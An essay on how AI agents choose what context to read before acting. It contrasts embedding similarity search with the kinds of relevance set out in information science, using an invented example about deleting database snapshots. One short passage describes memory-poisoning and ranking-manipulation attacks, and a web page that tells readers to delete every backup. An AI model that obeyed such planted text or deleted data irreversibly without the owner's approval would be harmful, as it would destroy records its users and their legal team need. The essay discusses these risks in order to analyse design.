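# Topical similarity and relevance to action: what context an AI agent should act on

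## How does an AI agent choose what to read before it acts?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things, to reach a goal that someone gave it. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as more text, and the model uses that text to write the next command.

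The model's context is all the text it receives as input when it produces its next output or action. This normally includes standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. The model's only other source of information is what it learned in training. Each run starts without any trace of the one before, so *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls language models "natively stateless". Developers make up for this with a memory store, a collection of past conversations, notes and facts that sits outside the model and lasts from one session to the next. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude all have long-term memory, according to *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of commercial agents.

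Agents also draw on ordinary document collections through retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and places them in a language model's context before it answers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, distinguish it from agent memory because it only reads from a fixed collection, whereas a memory system also writes, updates and discards. Both have to find the right text among many, and they mostly do so in the same way.

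A stored text has no effect on an agent until software puts it in the agent's context. Admission is the decision to put it there. Finding a text and admitting it are separate steps, so the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) treats retrieved memories as candidates until later steps select and insert them.

### Why something has to choose

The most obvious reason an AI agent has to choose what to read is that its model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about 1.33 tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists models with windows from 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens. The largest of these could hold *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens, but not a company's email archive.

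Long contexts also cost more. Belcak and colleagues found that, for three open models on rented hardware, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Agents use many tokens. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per programming problem for one coding model.

Reading more can also make an agent less accurate. Anthropic's guide describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information as its context grows, and advises developers to treat context as a finite resource. What fills the context may matter more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked small open models for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one model answered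 correctly at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and the task was artificial, so the figures may not apply to commercial agents.

Cutting the context down can also hurt performance. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 with a million-token window stayed ahead of the same model with 200,000 tokens throughout 12-hour tasks, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 at the end. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that compressing the context made success rates fall faster as tasks gained steps. But Belcak and colleagues found that frequent compression reduced the accuracy of leading models little, if at all. These findings conflict on how much of its own working history an agent should keep, but they have little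 bearing on the larger problem of choosing among an organisation's records, most of which don't fit even in a million-token window.

### Selection by similarity

The usual method first cuts every text into passages. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference page gives a default passage length of 800 tokens, or about 600 words. The default overlap between neighbouring passages is 400 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage should appear whole in the next.

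An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Within each system, every list has the same length, such as 384 numbers in the memory system of *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) or 256 by default in OpenAI's *file search* tool. The numbers are treated as coordinates, and the direction they define is what matters. A person could not read a meaning from any single number. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trace the method to models that learned from pairs of questions and passages, so they could match a question to a passage by meaning even when the two shared few words.

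The same embedding model converts the query, which is often just the user's latest message, into a vector. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, for instance, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) submitted each question to the memory systems they compared and let each system return up to three records.

The software now compares the request *q* with every stored passage *m*, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

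$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths. For a two-dimensional example, let the request be (3, 4) and a passage be (4, 3). The dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, each list has length √(9+16) = 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A second passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.60, so it ranks lower. A passage at (8, 6) points the same way as (4, 3) and also scores 0.96, because dividing by the lengths removes their effect. The score is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles.

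Last, the software keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, where *k* is chosen by the developer. Google Cloud's memory service for agents has a default *k* of 3, according to its *Fetch memories* page. The service ranks by the straight-line distance between embeddings, which gives the same order as the cosine if all the embeddings have the same length. Some systems also set a minimum score. *Causal Memory Policy* discards anything that scores below 0.3, even if fewer than *k* passages remain.

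### The snapshot example

Suppose Dana tells an agent to delete old customer database snapshots to free storage. A snapshot is a copy of a database at one moment. Dana, the company and the scores are invented. The agent's store holds five items.

| Item | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|
| A: an outdated guide to deleting snapshots | 0.82 |
| D: a web page that tells readers to delete every backup | 0.79 |
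| C: the current list of snapshots | 0.74 |
| E: Dana's earlier request to be asked before anything irreversible | 0.31 |
| B: an email in which the legal team says that all Harlow records must be kept | 0.22 |

When *k* is 3, the agent reads A (a procedure that no longer applies), D (a stranger's advice to delete everything) and C (a list of things to delete). Dana's request to be asked beforehand ranks fourth and the legal team's email ranks fifth, so the agent acts without seeing either of the two items that should stop it.

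The scores are made up, but the order is roughly what one would expect. The email contains nothing about snapshots, storage or deletion. It matters only because Harlow is one of the company's customers and some of the snapshots contain Harlow's records, a connection that the wording doesn't show.

Raising *k* to 5 would solve Dana's problem here, but only because the store is tiny. In a store of many thousands of passages, dozens of notes about snapshots could score between 0.31 and 0.74. Adding a minimum similarity score makes things slightly worse. With the 0.3 minimum in *Causal Memory Policy*, Dana's earlier request would barely qualify, and the legal email would not qualify whatever the value of *k*.

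### What designers add, and how common the method is

Many systems mix similarity with other signals, most often recency and importance. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, credits an influential version to Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Park and colleagues that combines three scores for each memory:

$$\text{score}=w_1\cdot\text{similarity}+w_2\cdot\text{recency}+w_3\cdot\text{importance}$$

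A language model rates importance, and the weights *w* set how much each part counts. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the most common memory pattern is a store of embeddings with time stamps and importance scores.

These additions would help Dana a little, because recency should push the outdated guide down. But if similarity, recency and importance have equal weights and are each scored from 0 to 1, the legal email would overtake the current list of snapshots only if its recency and importance together exceeded the list's by more than 0.52, the gap in similarity. The list is current, so nearly all of that difference would have to come from importance. In the code that the *Hitchhiker's Guide* prints, importance is a number stored with the memory and does not depend on what the agent is about to do. An email about Harlow's records therefore gets the same rating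 whether the task is to delete a database or to book a meeting room.

Liang and colleagues call selection by similarity the "dominant paradigm" in agent memory, and another survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), calls matching by embeddings the default choice in most memory frameworks. Individual systems are more varied. Of the fourteen methods that Zhou and colleagues classify, only three rely on semantic matching alone; others follow links in a graph, combine several kinds of search, or let a language model direct the search. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven open-source memory systems and found that all eleven rank stored items by a score, which may come from embeddings, shared words or a second model that rescores the candidates. Four use only this ranking. Two always place part of the memory, such as a user's preferences, in the context regardless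 of the request. Dana's wish to be asked first might well reach the agent in such a system, provided that someone or something had filed it as a preference.

Agents usually search by embeddings, and coding agents are the main exception. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) finds that commercial assistants, including Claude Code, mostly search by keyword with a tool called grep. Cursor and Antigravity, however, build an index of embeddings, according to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026). Sen and colleagues compared the two methods on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the results went straight into the context, grep beat embedding search by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points in every pairing of model and agent software. When the results went to a file that the agent had to open, embedding search won in five of the ten pairings.

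Keyword search still matches text by resemblance, but the agent chooses the words to match. Its advantage is that the agent can read the results and search again. A search for "Harlow" would find the legal team's email, which a search for "snapshot" would miss, but the agent would need a reason to try that name. Anthropic describes a partial remedy in Claude Code, which loads a file of standing instructions at the start of a session and leaves the agent to search for the rest. The agent would see Dana's earlier request if it were saved in such a file. The legal team's email probably would not be there, because somebody sent it for another purpose.

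Similarity search is simple and fast and needs no language model at search time, as *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out. It also works well on the tests researchers most often use. When He and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations, two rounds of plain retrieval from the raw history scored 90%. The best of the eleven dedicated memory systems scored 84%, as did putting the entire history in the context. *Jetriever* (2026) suggests a reason, which is that textual similarity works remarkably well when a question names the people or events it concerns. Dana's request names the thing to delete but not the reasons for leaving some of it alone, which Dana may not know.

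### Three questions behind one score

Liang and colleagues state the underlying assumption that a memory's relevance is the same as its semantic similarity to the query. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) contradicts it: "Similarity does not guarantee relevance." The snapshot example suggests that a similarity score is being used to answer three different questions: what a text is about, whether it bears on the action, and whether the agent may rely on it.

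| Item | Is it about deleting snapshots? | Does it bear on the action? | May the agent rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outdated guide | Yes | Yes, on how to carry it out | No, it is out of date |
| D: web page | Yes | Only if the agent takes orders from it | No, its author has no say over Dana's data |
| C: current list | Yes | Yes, on which snapshots exist | Yes |
| E: Dana's earlier request | Barely | Yes, the agent should ask first | Yes, unless Dana has withdrawn it |
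| B: legal team's email | No | Yes, some snapshots must stay | Yes, if it is genuine and the legal team has authority over these records |

Similarity is a fair measure of what a text is about, which information scientists call its topical relevance and distinguish from several other kinds of relevance. It doesn't directly answer the other two questions. A better embedding model might well score the guide and the web page even higher, since both are about deleting backups. Checking sources would keep out the web page but wouldn't bring in the legal email. A search for everything that bears on the deletion could find the email and still return the outdated guide.

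An agent needs to be especially careful about which texts it relies on, because outsiders can influence what a search returns. Liang and colleagues review attacks in which someone plants harmful records in an agent's memory just by conversing with it, without access to the store itself, and others that manipulate how memories rank in the search. Someone writing a web page can also choose words that match the requests people are likely to make. A high score then results partly from that choice of words, and it is no evidence that Dana, or anyone entitled to speak for the company, wants the agent to follow the advice.

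An agent that is about to delete something therefore needs a rule for choosing what to read that considers more than topic. Which kind of relevance should determine what enters its context before it acts, whose goals should relevance be measured against, and whose authority should the choice be subject to?

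## What kinds of relevance has information science distinguished?

Librarians sorted books by subject long before anyone searched them by computer. Their basic notion was aboutness, the property of being about some topic, and they left the searching to the reader. Information retrieval, which the mathematician and physicist Calvin Mooers named around 1950, added methods for the search itself, and users could now complain about the results. Saracevic (2007), an information scientist at Rutgers University who had also reviewed this literature in 1975, reports that the earliest discussions concerned "false drops", the unwanted items that a search returned along with the wanted ones. In 1955 Kent, Berry, Leuhrs and Perry proposed two measures of a search, which later writers came to call precision and recall:

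$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{relevant items returned}}{\text{all items returned}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant items returned}}{\text{all relevant items in the store}}$$

Both measures can be calculated only after someone has decided which items are relevant. In the snapshot example, the search returned three of the five stored items: the outdated guide (A), the web page (D) and the current list of snapshots (C). If the relevant items are the ones about deleting snapshots or backups, the search found all of them and nothing else, so precision and recall are both 1. Suppose instead that an item is relevant only if it bears on the deletion and the agent may rely on it. The relevant items are then the current list, the legal team's email (B) and Dana's request to be asked first (E). Of these, the search returned only the list, so both measures drop to 1/3.

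At a 1958 conference, Brian Vickery distinguished relevance to a subject from "user relevance", which concerns what the user needs. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, a history covering about 160 papers, dates the field's explicit recognition of relevance to that conference, while Saracevic dates it to 1955.

The pioneers of information retrieval could have built their field around uncertainty instead of relevance, as the designers of expert systems (programs that reason from if-then rules) did with theirs. Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, remarks that retrieval theory, practice and evaluation would then have looked very different.

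### Relevance as a relation

Saracevic describes relevance in general as a connection between one thing, usually a text or the information in it, and a context, such as a question, a task or a state of mind. The two are connected in a particular respect, such as topic or usefulness, and the connection can be stronger or weaker.

The legal team's email has almost no topical relevance to the wording of Dana's request, but it is very useful for deciding whether to delete the snapshots. So the question "Is this email relevant?" can't be answered until someone specifies what the email should be relevant to and whether relevance is judged by topic or by usefulness.

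Saracevic's 1975 review had offered a longer pattern that included whoever judges relevance (a user, a judge or an information specialist). The four-letter version omits the judge. The judge is worth considering for agents because it is often software, and Saracevic points out that designers and programmers build their own assumptions about relevance into software.

### Saracevic's five kinds

By 1996 Saracevic saw an "(uneasy) consensus" forming around five kinds of relevance. They differ in what a text relates to and in the criterion for judging the relation.

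| Kind | What the text relates to | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| System (algorithmic) | The query, under a given search procedure | How well the procedure infers relevance, compared with others |
| Topical (subject) | The topic that the query expresses | Aboutness |
| Cognitive (pertinence) | What the user knows and needs to know | Fit with the user's knowledge, informativeness, novelty, quality |
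| Situational (utility) | The situation, task or problem at hand | Usefulness in deciding, appropriateness to the problem, reduction of uncertainty |
| Motivational (affective) | The user's intents, goals and motivations | Satisfaction, success, accomplishment |

In the snapshot example, system relevance is the cosine score together with the rule that keeps the top three. It depends on the procedure as well as the text. A keyword search for "Harlow" would put the legal team's email at the top, even though the email and the company's obligations would be the same. *Contexts of relevance for information retrieval system design* (Cosijn and Bothma, 2006) defines system relevance by the similarity between features of the query and features of the text, and says the user has no influence on it. A cosine between two embeddings fits this definition reasonably well.

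The guide, the web page and the list all have topical relevance. Cosine similarity is only a proxy for this, and it works because texts on the same topic tend to have similar embeddings. It can also be high for texts on different topics. For example, a note about holiday snapshots might score well against Dana's request while being about something else.

Cognitive relevance is harder to apply to an agent, because Saracevic's user both has the need and reads the results, whereas here Dana has the need and the model reads the results. A novelty filter would exclude Dana's earlier request if it compared texts with what Dana already knows, but would admit it if it compared them with the model's context, which doesn't yet contain the request.

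The list, the legal email and Dana's request all have situational relevance, since each affects which snapshots the agent should delete or whether it should go ahead. The guide has little, even though it is on topic, because its steps no longer work. The web page is harder to classify because it gives definite instructions for the task, but the situational criteria don't include whether its author has any say over Dana's data.

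Dana wants free storage and, judging by the earlier request, no irreversible surprises. The web page serves one goal and endangers the other, so its motivational relevance depends on which goal has priority.

### Schutz and the course of action

Saracevic took the idea of several interacting relevances from Alfred Schutz, a philosopher who studied how people find their way through everyday life. In Schutz's account, published in 1970, a person at any moment attends to a theme against a horizon of past experience, social background and physical surroundings. Schutz distinguished three types of relevance, which Saracevic summarises. Topical relevance makes something stand out from the horizon as a problem, so that it becomes the theme. Interpretational relevance gives the theme meaning by connecting it to what the person already knows. Motivational relevance concerns which of several interpretations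 the person selects, and refers to the course of action to follow.

If a human administrator came across the legal team's email halfway through the deletion, a routine chore would become a problem, which is topical relevance in Schutz's sense. The administrator would then use what they know about the company to work out whether "Harlow records" includes copies of a database. One reading permits the deletion and another forbids it. Choosing which reading to act on, or deciding to stop and ask, is a matter of motivational relevance.

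Schutz's topical relevance differs from aboutness. The email has plenty of topical relevance in Schutz's sense but almost none in Saracevic's. Schutz also put the course of action under motivational relevance, whereas Saracevic puts usefulness in decision making under situational relevance and defines motivational relevance by satisfaction and success. The scheme included action from the beginning, so the concern with it did not originate with people who build agents.

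### Revisions to the list

Erica Cosijn and Peter Ingwersen revised Saracevic's list in 2000. They kept system, topical, cognitive and situational relevance, but reclassified affective relevance as a dimension, like time, that can accompany any of the more subjective kinds. In its place they added socio-cognitive relevance, which relates a text to a task as people see it within a particular organisation or culture.

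This addition helps with the web page. Dana's company lets an email from the legal team stop a deletion, but not the same words from a stranger. Cosijn and Bothma doubt that improvements to search systems will easily capture such differences. They suggest that metadata (recorded facts about a document, such as its type, source and relation to other documents) is probably the best solution. The legal email and the web page would have plainly different metadata, but a comparison of their wording would not use it.

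Cosijn tested the revised model on 33 people, from undergraduates writing an essay to researchers writing articles, who judged 497 documents they had found for their work. Situational relevance had more to do with carrying out the work than the search. The test supports the list as a description of how academics judge documents, but provides little evidence about other occupations. Saracevic's 2007 version of the five kinds adopts only part of the revision. It keeps affective relevance and broadens situational relevance to include social and cultural factors.

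Stefano Mizzaro, a computer scientist at the University of Udine, thought that the field's vocabulary still ran too many things together. Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval* (1998), places each notion of relevance on four dimensions:

- Information resource: a surrogate (a stand-in such as a title or abstract), the document itself, or the information a reader gets from it.
- Representation of the problem: the query in the system's language, the request in ordinary language, the need as the user perceives it, or the real need.
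- Time: any point from the moment the need arises until its satisfaction.
- Components: topic, task and context, alone or in any combination. Context covers everything else that affects the search, such as what the user already knows or how much time there is.

Three resources, four representations and seven combinations of components make 84 notions of relevance at any one moment. Mizzaro then orders them. One notion ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A classical retrieval system works near the bottom of this order, and the user cares about the top:

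$$\text{rel}(\text{Surrogate},\text{Query},t(q_0),\{\text{Topic}\})$$

$$\text{rel}(\text{Information},\text{Real need},t(f),\{\text{Topic},\text{Task},\text{Context}\})$$

Here *t*(*q*₀) is the time of the initial query and *t*(*f*) is the end of the search. The order is partial, so relevance to the topic alone ranks neither above nor below relevance to the task alone. In Mizzaro's terms, a retrieval system uses the relevance at the bottom of the order to judge the relevance at the top. Similarity search does much the same, with the passage's embedding as the surrogate and the embedding of Dana's message as the query.

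A query can differ greatly from the real need even when everyone is competent. In Mizzaro's example, a professor assigns a paper on applications of artificial intelligence to information filtering. The student, unsure what filtering is, thinks the subject is information retrieval and asks for documents on that from an intermediary, who searches for "artificial intelligence AND information retrieval". Documents that match this query perfectly may be useless for the paper, and the student also needs an explanation of filtering, which nobody has asked for. Ingwersen, in *Cognitive Information Retrieval* (2001), describes a related habit called the "label effect", in which even people who know exactly what they are missing tend to ask for it in very few words. Dana's request to delete old snapshots looks like a label of this kind.

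Mizzaro listed four ways to move a system up the order: search full texts, accept requests in ordinary language, allow repeated interaction, and model the user's task and context. Current agents largely do the first three, but similarity search does much less to model the task. When a request mentions a task, the embedding model treats it as more content to match. In Dana's request, the word "delete" therefore favours a page that tells readers to delete every backup.

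The gain from modelling the task could be large. Mizzaro imagines a database divided equally among books, journal articles and conference papers, and a user who can only use books. A search by topic alone will probably return at least two unusable items for every usable one, so a system that accounted for the task could ideally triple its precision. Filtering for books is easy because a catalogue records which items are books, but an agent has no such field for whether an email should stop a deletion.

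Saracevic objects that Mizzaro's dimensions do not form a space, since they define no distances between kinds of relevance. Mizzaro concedes that a metric is still missing and thinks only experiments could supply it. Until then, a designer can tell which changes move a system toward a higher kind of relevance, but not which change would help most.

### What people look for in a text

From about 1990, several researchers asked people directly why they accepted or rejected a text. For the dissertation *Users' criteria for evaluation in multimedia information seeking and use situations*, Schamber (1991) interviewed 30 people whose jobs required decisions based on the weather and sorted the reasons they gave for their evaluations. Most criteria came up regardless of the source or format, and Schamber concluded that they belong to the situation as a whole.

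The number of criteria depends on how finely they are divided. Schamber's dissertation has 32 categories. According to Saracevic, a conference paper from the same year has ten criteria in three categories. The 2007 review gives 22 categories in ten groups.

*User-defined relevance criteria* (Barry, 1994) studied 18 people at a university who had requested a literature search for their own work. They marked the passages that made them want to pursue a document or drop it, and Barry interviewed them about each mark. Their answers yielded 23 categories of relevance criteria in seven groups. Some concerned the document, such as its content or its references to other sources. Others were subjective, such as whether the reader agreed with the document, or came from the reader's circumstances, such as a deadline. *The identification of user criteria of relevance and document characteristics* (Barry,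 1993) also listed recency and accuracy, and examined how readers predicted such qualities from visible features like the author and the date.

When Barry and Schamber compared their results in 1998, they found that ten criteria were shared and that the criteria largely overlapped, although one group used weather reports and the other academic literature. Saracevic (2007), in a companion review of the experiments, calls this the only attempt at a "badly needed generalization" based on a detailed analysis of data. Other researchers drew up similar lists. Fidel and Crandall, for instance, listened to 15 engineers think aloud as they kept or discarded technical reports, and recorded 13 reasons for finding a report relevant and 14 for finding it irrelevant.

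These studies are good evidence that people want more from a text than the right topic, but they don't show that topic is unimportant. Criteria about content were among the most common in Barry and Schamber's comparison and in several other studies. How often people mention a criterion in an interview is also a poor guide to how much it affects their decisions.

Barry's design has another limit that matters for agents. The participants judged documents that a search had already found, so the study can show why people reject a text on the right topic, but not how many useful texts the search missed because they were on another topic. Readers who care about recency and accuracy would reject the guide to deleting snapshots, but they would never see the legal team's email because the search would have missed it.

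### Blind to users, blind to systems

By 1996 relevance research had split into two communities that hardly affected each other. One built and tested search systems and treated the user as nothing more than a query. Saracevic called this systems framework "user blind". The other studied people and their situations but said little about how a system should work, and he called this situational framework "systems blind".

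Ingwersen gives a similar account of the years before 1992. Systems researchers tuned their algorithms on small test collections without real users. User researchers mostly watched people work with commercial systems that returned exact matches, and few of these researchers knew much about the experimental engines that ranked texts by degree of match. User researchers often said their findings would inform design. Systems researchers replied, in Saracevic's paraphrase, "Tell us what to do and we will do it", but user researchers told them little.

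Saracevic criticizes both sides and argues that no kind of relevance is the only one that matters, because the kinds depend on one another. People usually infer topical relevance from what a system returns, then use it to judge cognitive and situational relevance, and their motives probably govern all these judgements. A theory that included only one kind would only partly explain why any search succeeds or fails.

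This is a persuasive description of people using search systems, but it assumes that the system offers candidates and a person works out what they mean for the problem at hand. Although Saracevic called "intelligent agent" an oxymoron in 2007, an agent now does much of the person's part as well, and it may act before Dana has looked at anything. The model can detect that a guide is out of date after reading it, but it can't take into account an email that the search left out.

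Saracevic acknowledges that a classification doesn't explain how people reach their judgements or how the kinds of relevance interact. It also doesn't establish which kind should take priority when they conflict. An agent with room for three items could follow either of two recognised kinds. Selecting by topic, it would read the guide, the web page and the list, while selecting by bearing on the decision, it might read the list, Dana's request and the legal email.

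Some writers favored one kind of relevance over others. William Cooper argued in 1973 that retrieval systems should be evaluated by their utility, and Stephen Harter argued in 1992 for a standard based on effects on the reader's state of mind. Mizzaro's order also implies a preference, since it puts the user's real need at the top. But the user's need is a doubtful standard when the company's legal team has forbidden what the user is asking for.

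## Can a text matter without being about the topic?

A person who studies how young children form concepts may get no help from writings on that subject but a great deal from writings about chimpanzees. Patrick Wilson, who trained as a philosopher and taught librarianship at Berkeley, gave this example in 1968. According to White's *Patrick Wilson*, an introduction to his thought, he meant that a text can be most useful for understanding something other than its own subject.

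If that is right, being about the topic is neither sufficient nor necessary for relevance. The writings on children's concepts are on topic but don't help, while the writings on chimpanzees help despite being about something else. Likewise, in the snapshot example, the outdated guide is on topic but unhelpful, and the legal team's email helps even though it is off topic.

Wilson then imagined two indexes of the same writings, with the same headings. One lists each item under the heading that best describes its subject, and the other lists it under the heading whose serious students it would help most. Wilson thought it conceivable that no item would appear under the same heading in both, but more likely that the indexes would differ only occasionally.

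Some evidence suggests that a text can matter without being about the topic. In 1955 Eugene Garfield examined 23 papers that cited Hans Selye's classic article on the "general adaptation syndrome" in endocrinology. White reports that these papers supplied evidence for Selye's theory from various fields, yet *Index Medicus*, a subject index to the medical literature, listed none of them under Adaptation. However, this example covers a single cited article, and Garfield chose it while promoting a rival kind of index, which records which papers cite which. A subject heading is also much cruder than an embedding, which might have found a few of the 23 papers.

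These examples leave "help" undefined. William Cooper, a colleague of Wilson's at Berkeley, replaced it with something exact.

### A place in the proof

Cooper's *A definition of relevance for information retrieval* (1971) treats a store as a collection of sentences and defines relevance by logical consequence. It starts with a yes-or-no question and writes both possible answers as statements. A premise set is any group of stored sentences that entails one of the answers, meaning the answer must be true if all the sentences in the group are true. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence stops it from entailing the answer. A stored sentence is relevant to the question if it belongs to at least one minimal premise set for either answer.

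Mizzaro puts this in symbols. A sentence *s* is relevant to an answer *r* if there is some set *M* of stored sentences such that

$$s\in M,\qquad M\models r,\qquad M\setminus\{s\}\not\models r$$

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The formula tests only whether *s* is indispensable, which is enough because trimming *M* down to a minimal set may remove other sentences but never *s*.

Suppose the question is whether snapshot 12 must be kept. The legal team wrote in an email that all Harlow records must be kept, and the current snapshot list shows that snapshot 12 holds Harlow records.

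| Sentences considered | Do they entail "snapshot 12 must be kept"? |
|---|---|
| The email's and the list's | Yes |
| The email's alone | No, snapshot 12 might hold some other customer's records |
| The list's alone | No, nobody might need Harlow's records any more |
| Both, plus "snapshots fill 40% of the disk" | Yes, but they still do without the extra sentence |

The email's sentence and the list's sentence therefore form a minimal premise set, so each is relevant. The sentence about the disk is not relevant unless it is used in some other proof. Cooper requires minimality because a valid proof stays valid when a sentence is added to it. Without that requirement, every sentence in the store would count as relevant to every question the store could answer.

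The inference depends on "Harlow records" meaning every copy of them. If the legal team would be satisfied with one surviving copy, the two sentences entail nothing about snapshot 12 without a third, such as "snapshot 12 holds the only copy".

Relevance here does not depend on topic. The email is relevant to this question. The outdated guide is not, because no proof of either answer needs it.

### Where the definition strains

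Most evidence supports a conclusion without entailing it. Suppose the list gives only the server each snapshot came from and, according to a note elsewhere, nine in ten snapshots from snapshot 12's server hold Harlow records. A careful administrator would stop and check. But the note has no relevance under Cooper's definition, because snapshot 12 could be one of those that don't hold Harlow records.

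Redundancy causes another problem. If colleagues have forwarded the legal email ten times, each copy forms its own minimal premise set with the entry in the list, so all ten copies are relevant. Minimality removes unneeded sentences from each proof but still allows several proofs of the same conclusion. An agent with room for three items could therefore choose three copies of the email and leave out the list.

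Contradictions are a worse problem, and they are common in memory stores because old notes remain beside the notes that replaced them. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement. An old note that snapshot 3 exists and a new note that it doesn't therefore together entail that the meeting room is free on Thursday. Neither note entails this alone, so under the formula both are relevant to booking a room. Requiring premise sets to be consistent would fix this.

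The definition also doesn't require the premises to be credible. The web page's instruction to delete every backup, together with the fact that snapshot 12 is a backup, makes a valid argument for deleting it. Cooper also counts a document as relevant if it contains at least one relevant sentence, so a thousand-page manual can qualify as easily as a one-line email, which is a problem when space is limited.

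For reasons like these, Huang and Soergel (2006) judge in *An evidence perspective on topical relevance types and its implications* that the definition can rarely be applied literally, but consider it fundamental when read broadly. Later theorists mostly loosened it. Amati and Georgatos note in *Relevance as Deduction* that most logical models of retrieval use probabilities, or something similar, to handle uncertainty.

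Even with probabilities, somebody still has to ask whether snapshot 12 must be kept. Dana asked only for free storage, and Cooper's definition doesn't cover where the right question comes from.

### Concerns and evidence

Wilson's 1973 paper "Situational Relevance" proposes that the questions come from a person's concerns. A feature of the world is a concern if it could be in any of several states and the person prefers some of those states to others. Each concern raises the question of which state the feature is in now, and Wilson calls the possible answers a concern set. The person also has a stock of beliefs, including some about these concerns.

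An item of information is then relevant if it raises or lowers the probability of some answer the person cares about. If *h* is the answer, *e* the new item and *K* the rest of what the person believes, the condition is

$$P(h\mid e,K)\neq P(h\mid K)$$

White adapts one of Wilson's examples. A customer believes they have at least $150 in the bank and would rather have at least that much than less. A statement of today's balance is directly relevant because it is one of the answers in the concern set. News that the customer's cheque for $175 has bounced is not one of the answers, but it makes the belief much less probable, so Wilson calls it indirectly relevant. It doesn't refute the belief, since the balance might be $160. Cooper's definition would therefore give this news no relevance unless other stored facts completed a proof, while Wilson's gives it a lot.

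The same is true of the note about the server. If one in five snapshots holds Harlow records, learning which server snapshot 12 came from raises the probability that it holds them from 0.2 to 0.9. But nearly any text shifts some probability slightly, so Wilson's condition needs a cutoff, which the formula doesn't supply.

Wilson insisted that situational relevance is a matter of logic, not psychology. News of the bounced cheque bears on the customer's balance whether or not the customer reads the bank's messages, asked for the news or is pleased to get it. So the legal email could be relevant to Dana's situation before Dana has heard of it. Relevant information also need not be new to its recipient. Wilson called information "significant" if it is relevant, is new to the person when it arrives and changes their view of how things stand. News that nothing has changed can be significant too,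 if the person expected a change.

Wilson's account is objective about evidence but takes the person's concerns and preferences as given. If Dana cares only about disk space, the legal email is relevant only insofar as a dispute with the legal team would leave Dana worse off.

A concern also differs from an interest. Someone can be curious about film noir without wanting it to be one way or another, and then there is nothing they ought to know about it. In his 1977 book *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, Wilson added that a concern carries a commitment to act, if necessary, to bring about the preferred state. Situational relevance therefore fits an agent better than a reader in a library, because an agent about to delete something has made that kind of commitment on Dana's behalf.

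### Texts that matter only together

An observation in Wilson's 1977 book bears on similarity search. Someone making a practical decision, such as whether to sell the car and use public transport, may need several items that are useful together but have little in common by topic. These might be a bus timetable, a garage bill and a letter about a change of workplace. Wilson gave this as one reason a large, well-indexed library often fails such a person.

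Cooper's definition explains why this happens. A premise set proves something as a whole, and its members can come from anywhere. In the example, the email's sentence is relevant only because the list's sentence is also in the store. If the entry for snapshot 12 were deleted and no other text filled the gap, the email would lose its logical relevance to the question, even though its wording would be the same. A text's contribution can thus depend on which other texts are available, and when it does, it makes more sense to call the set relevant than each member by itself.

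No system that gives each text a fixed score and adds the scores can represent this. Neither the email nor the list can settle anything about snapshot 12 alone, so each scores 0 and the sum is 0, even though the two together settle the matter. An agent that has the list but not the email sees only a harmless-looking inventory entry and has no reason to hesitate.

Retrieval theorists have long known that one text's relevance can depend on other texts. William Goffman argued in 1964, as Mizzaro reports, that a proper measure of relevance must account for relations among documents as well as each document's relation to the request. *Beyond topicality* (1982) argues that one can judge whether a document is on topic without looking at any other, but that its relevance depends on how much it informs the person, which depends on the other documents. Michael Gordon and Peter Lenk worked out in 1991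 that ranking documents by estimated probability of relevance is the best policy only if the estimates match the true probabilities, carry no uncertainty, and concern judgements that are independent of one another.

Most of this work dealt with overlap. A document is less useful once you have read another with the same contents, and software can reduce such repetition fairly easily by comparing the candidates with each other. Texts that complete one another, as the email and the list do, are harder to handle. Comparing their wording won't show that they belong together, and a filter that favours variety is no more likely to pick the email than any of a thousand other texts that differ from the list.

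Using texts together also takes work. Wilson supposed that most people will study at most one source for any given decision, because a second source that agrees with the first adds little, and one that disagrees is something the reader has to reconcile with it. He did not measure this, but his conjecture points to the effort of reading, which both logical accounts leave out.

### Effect against effort

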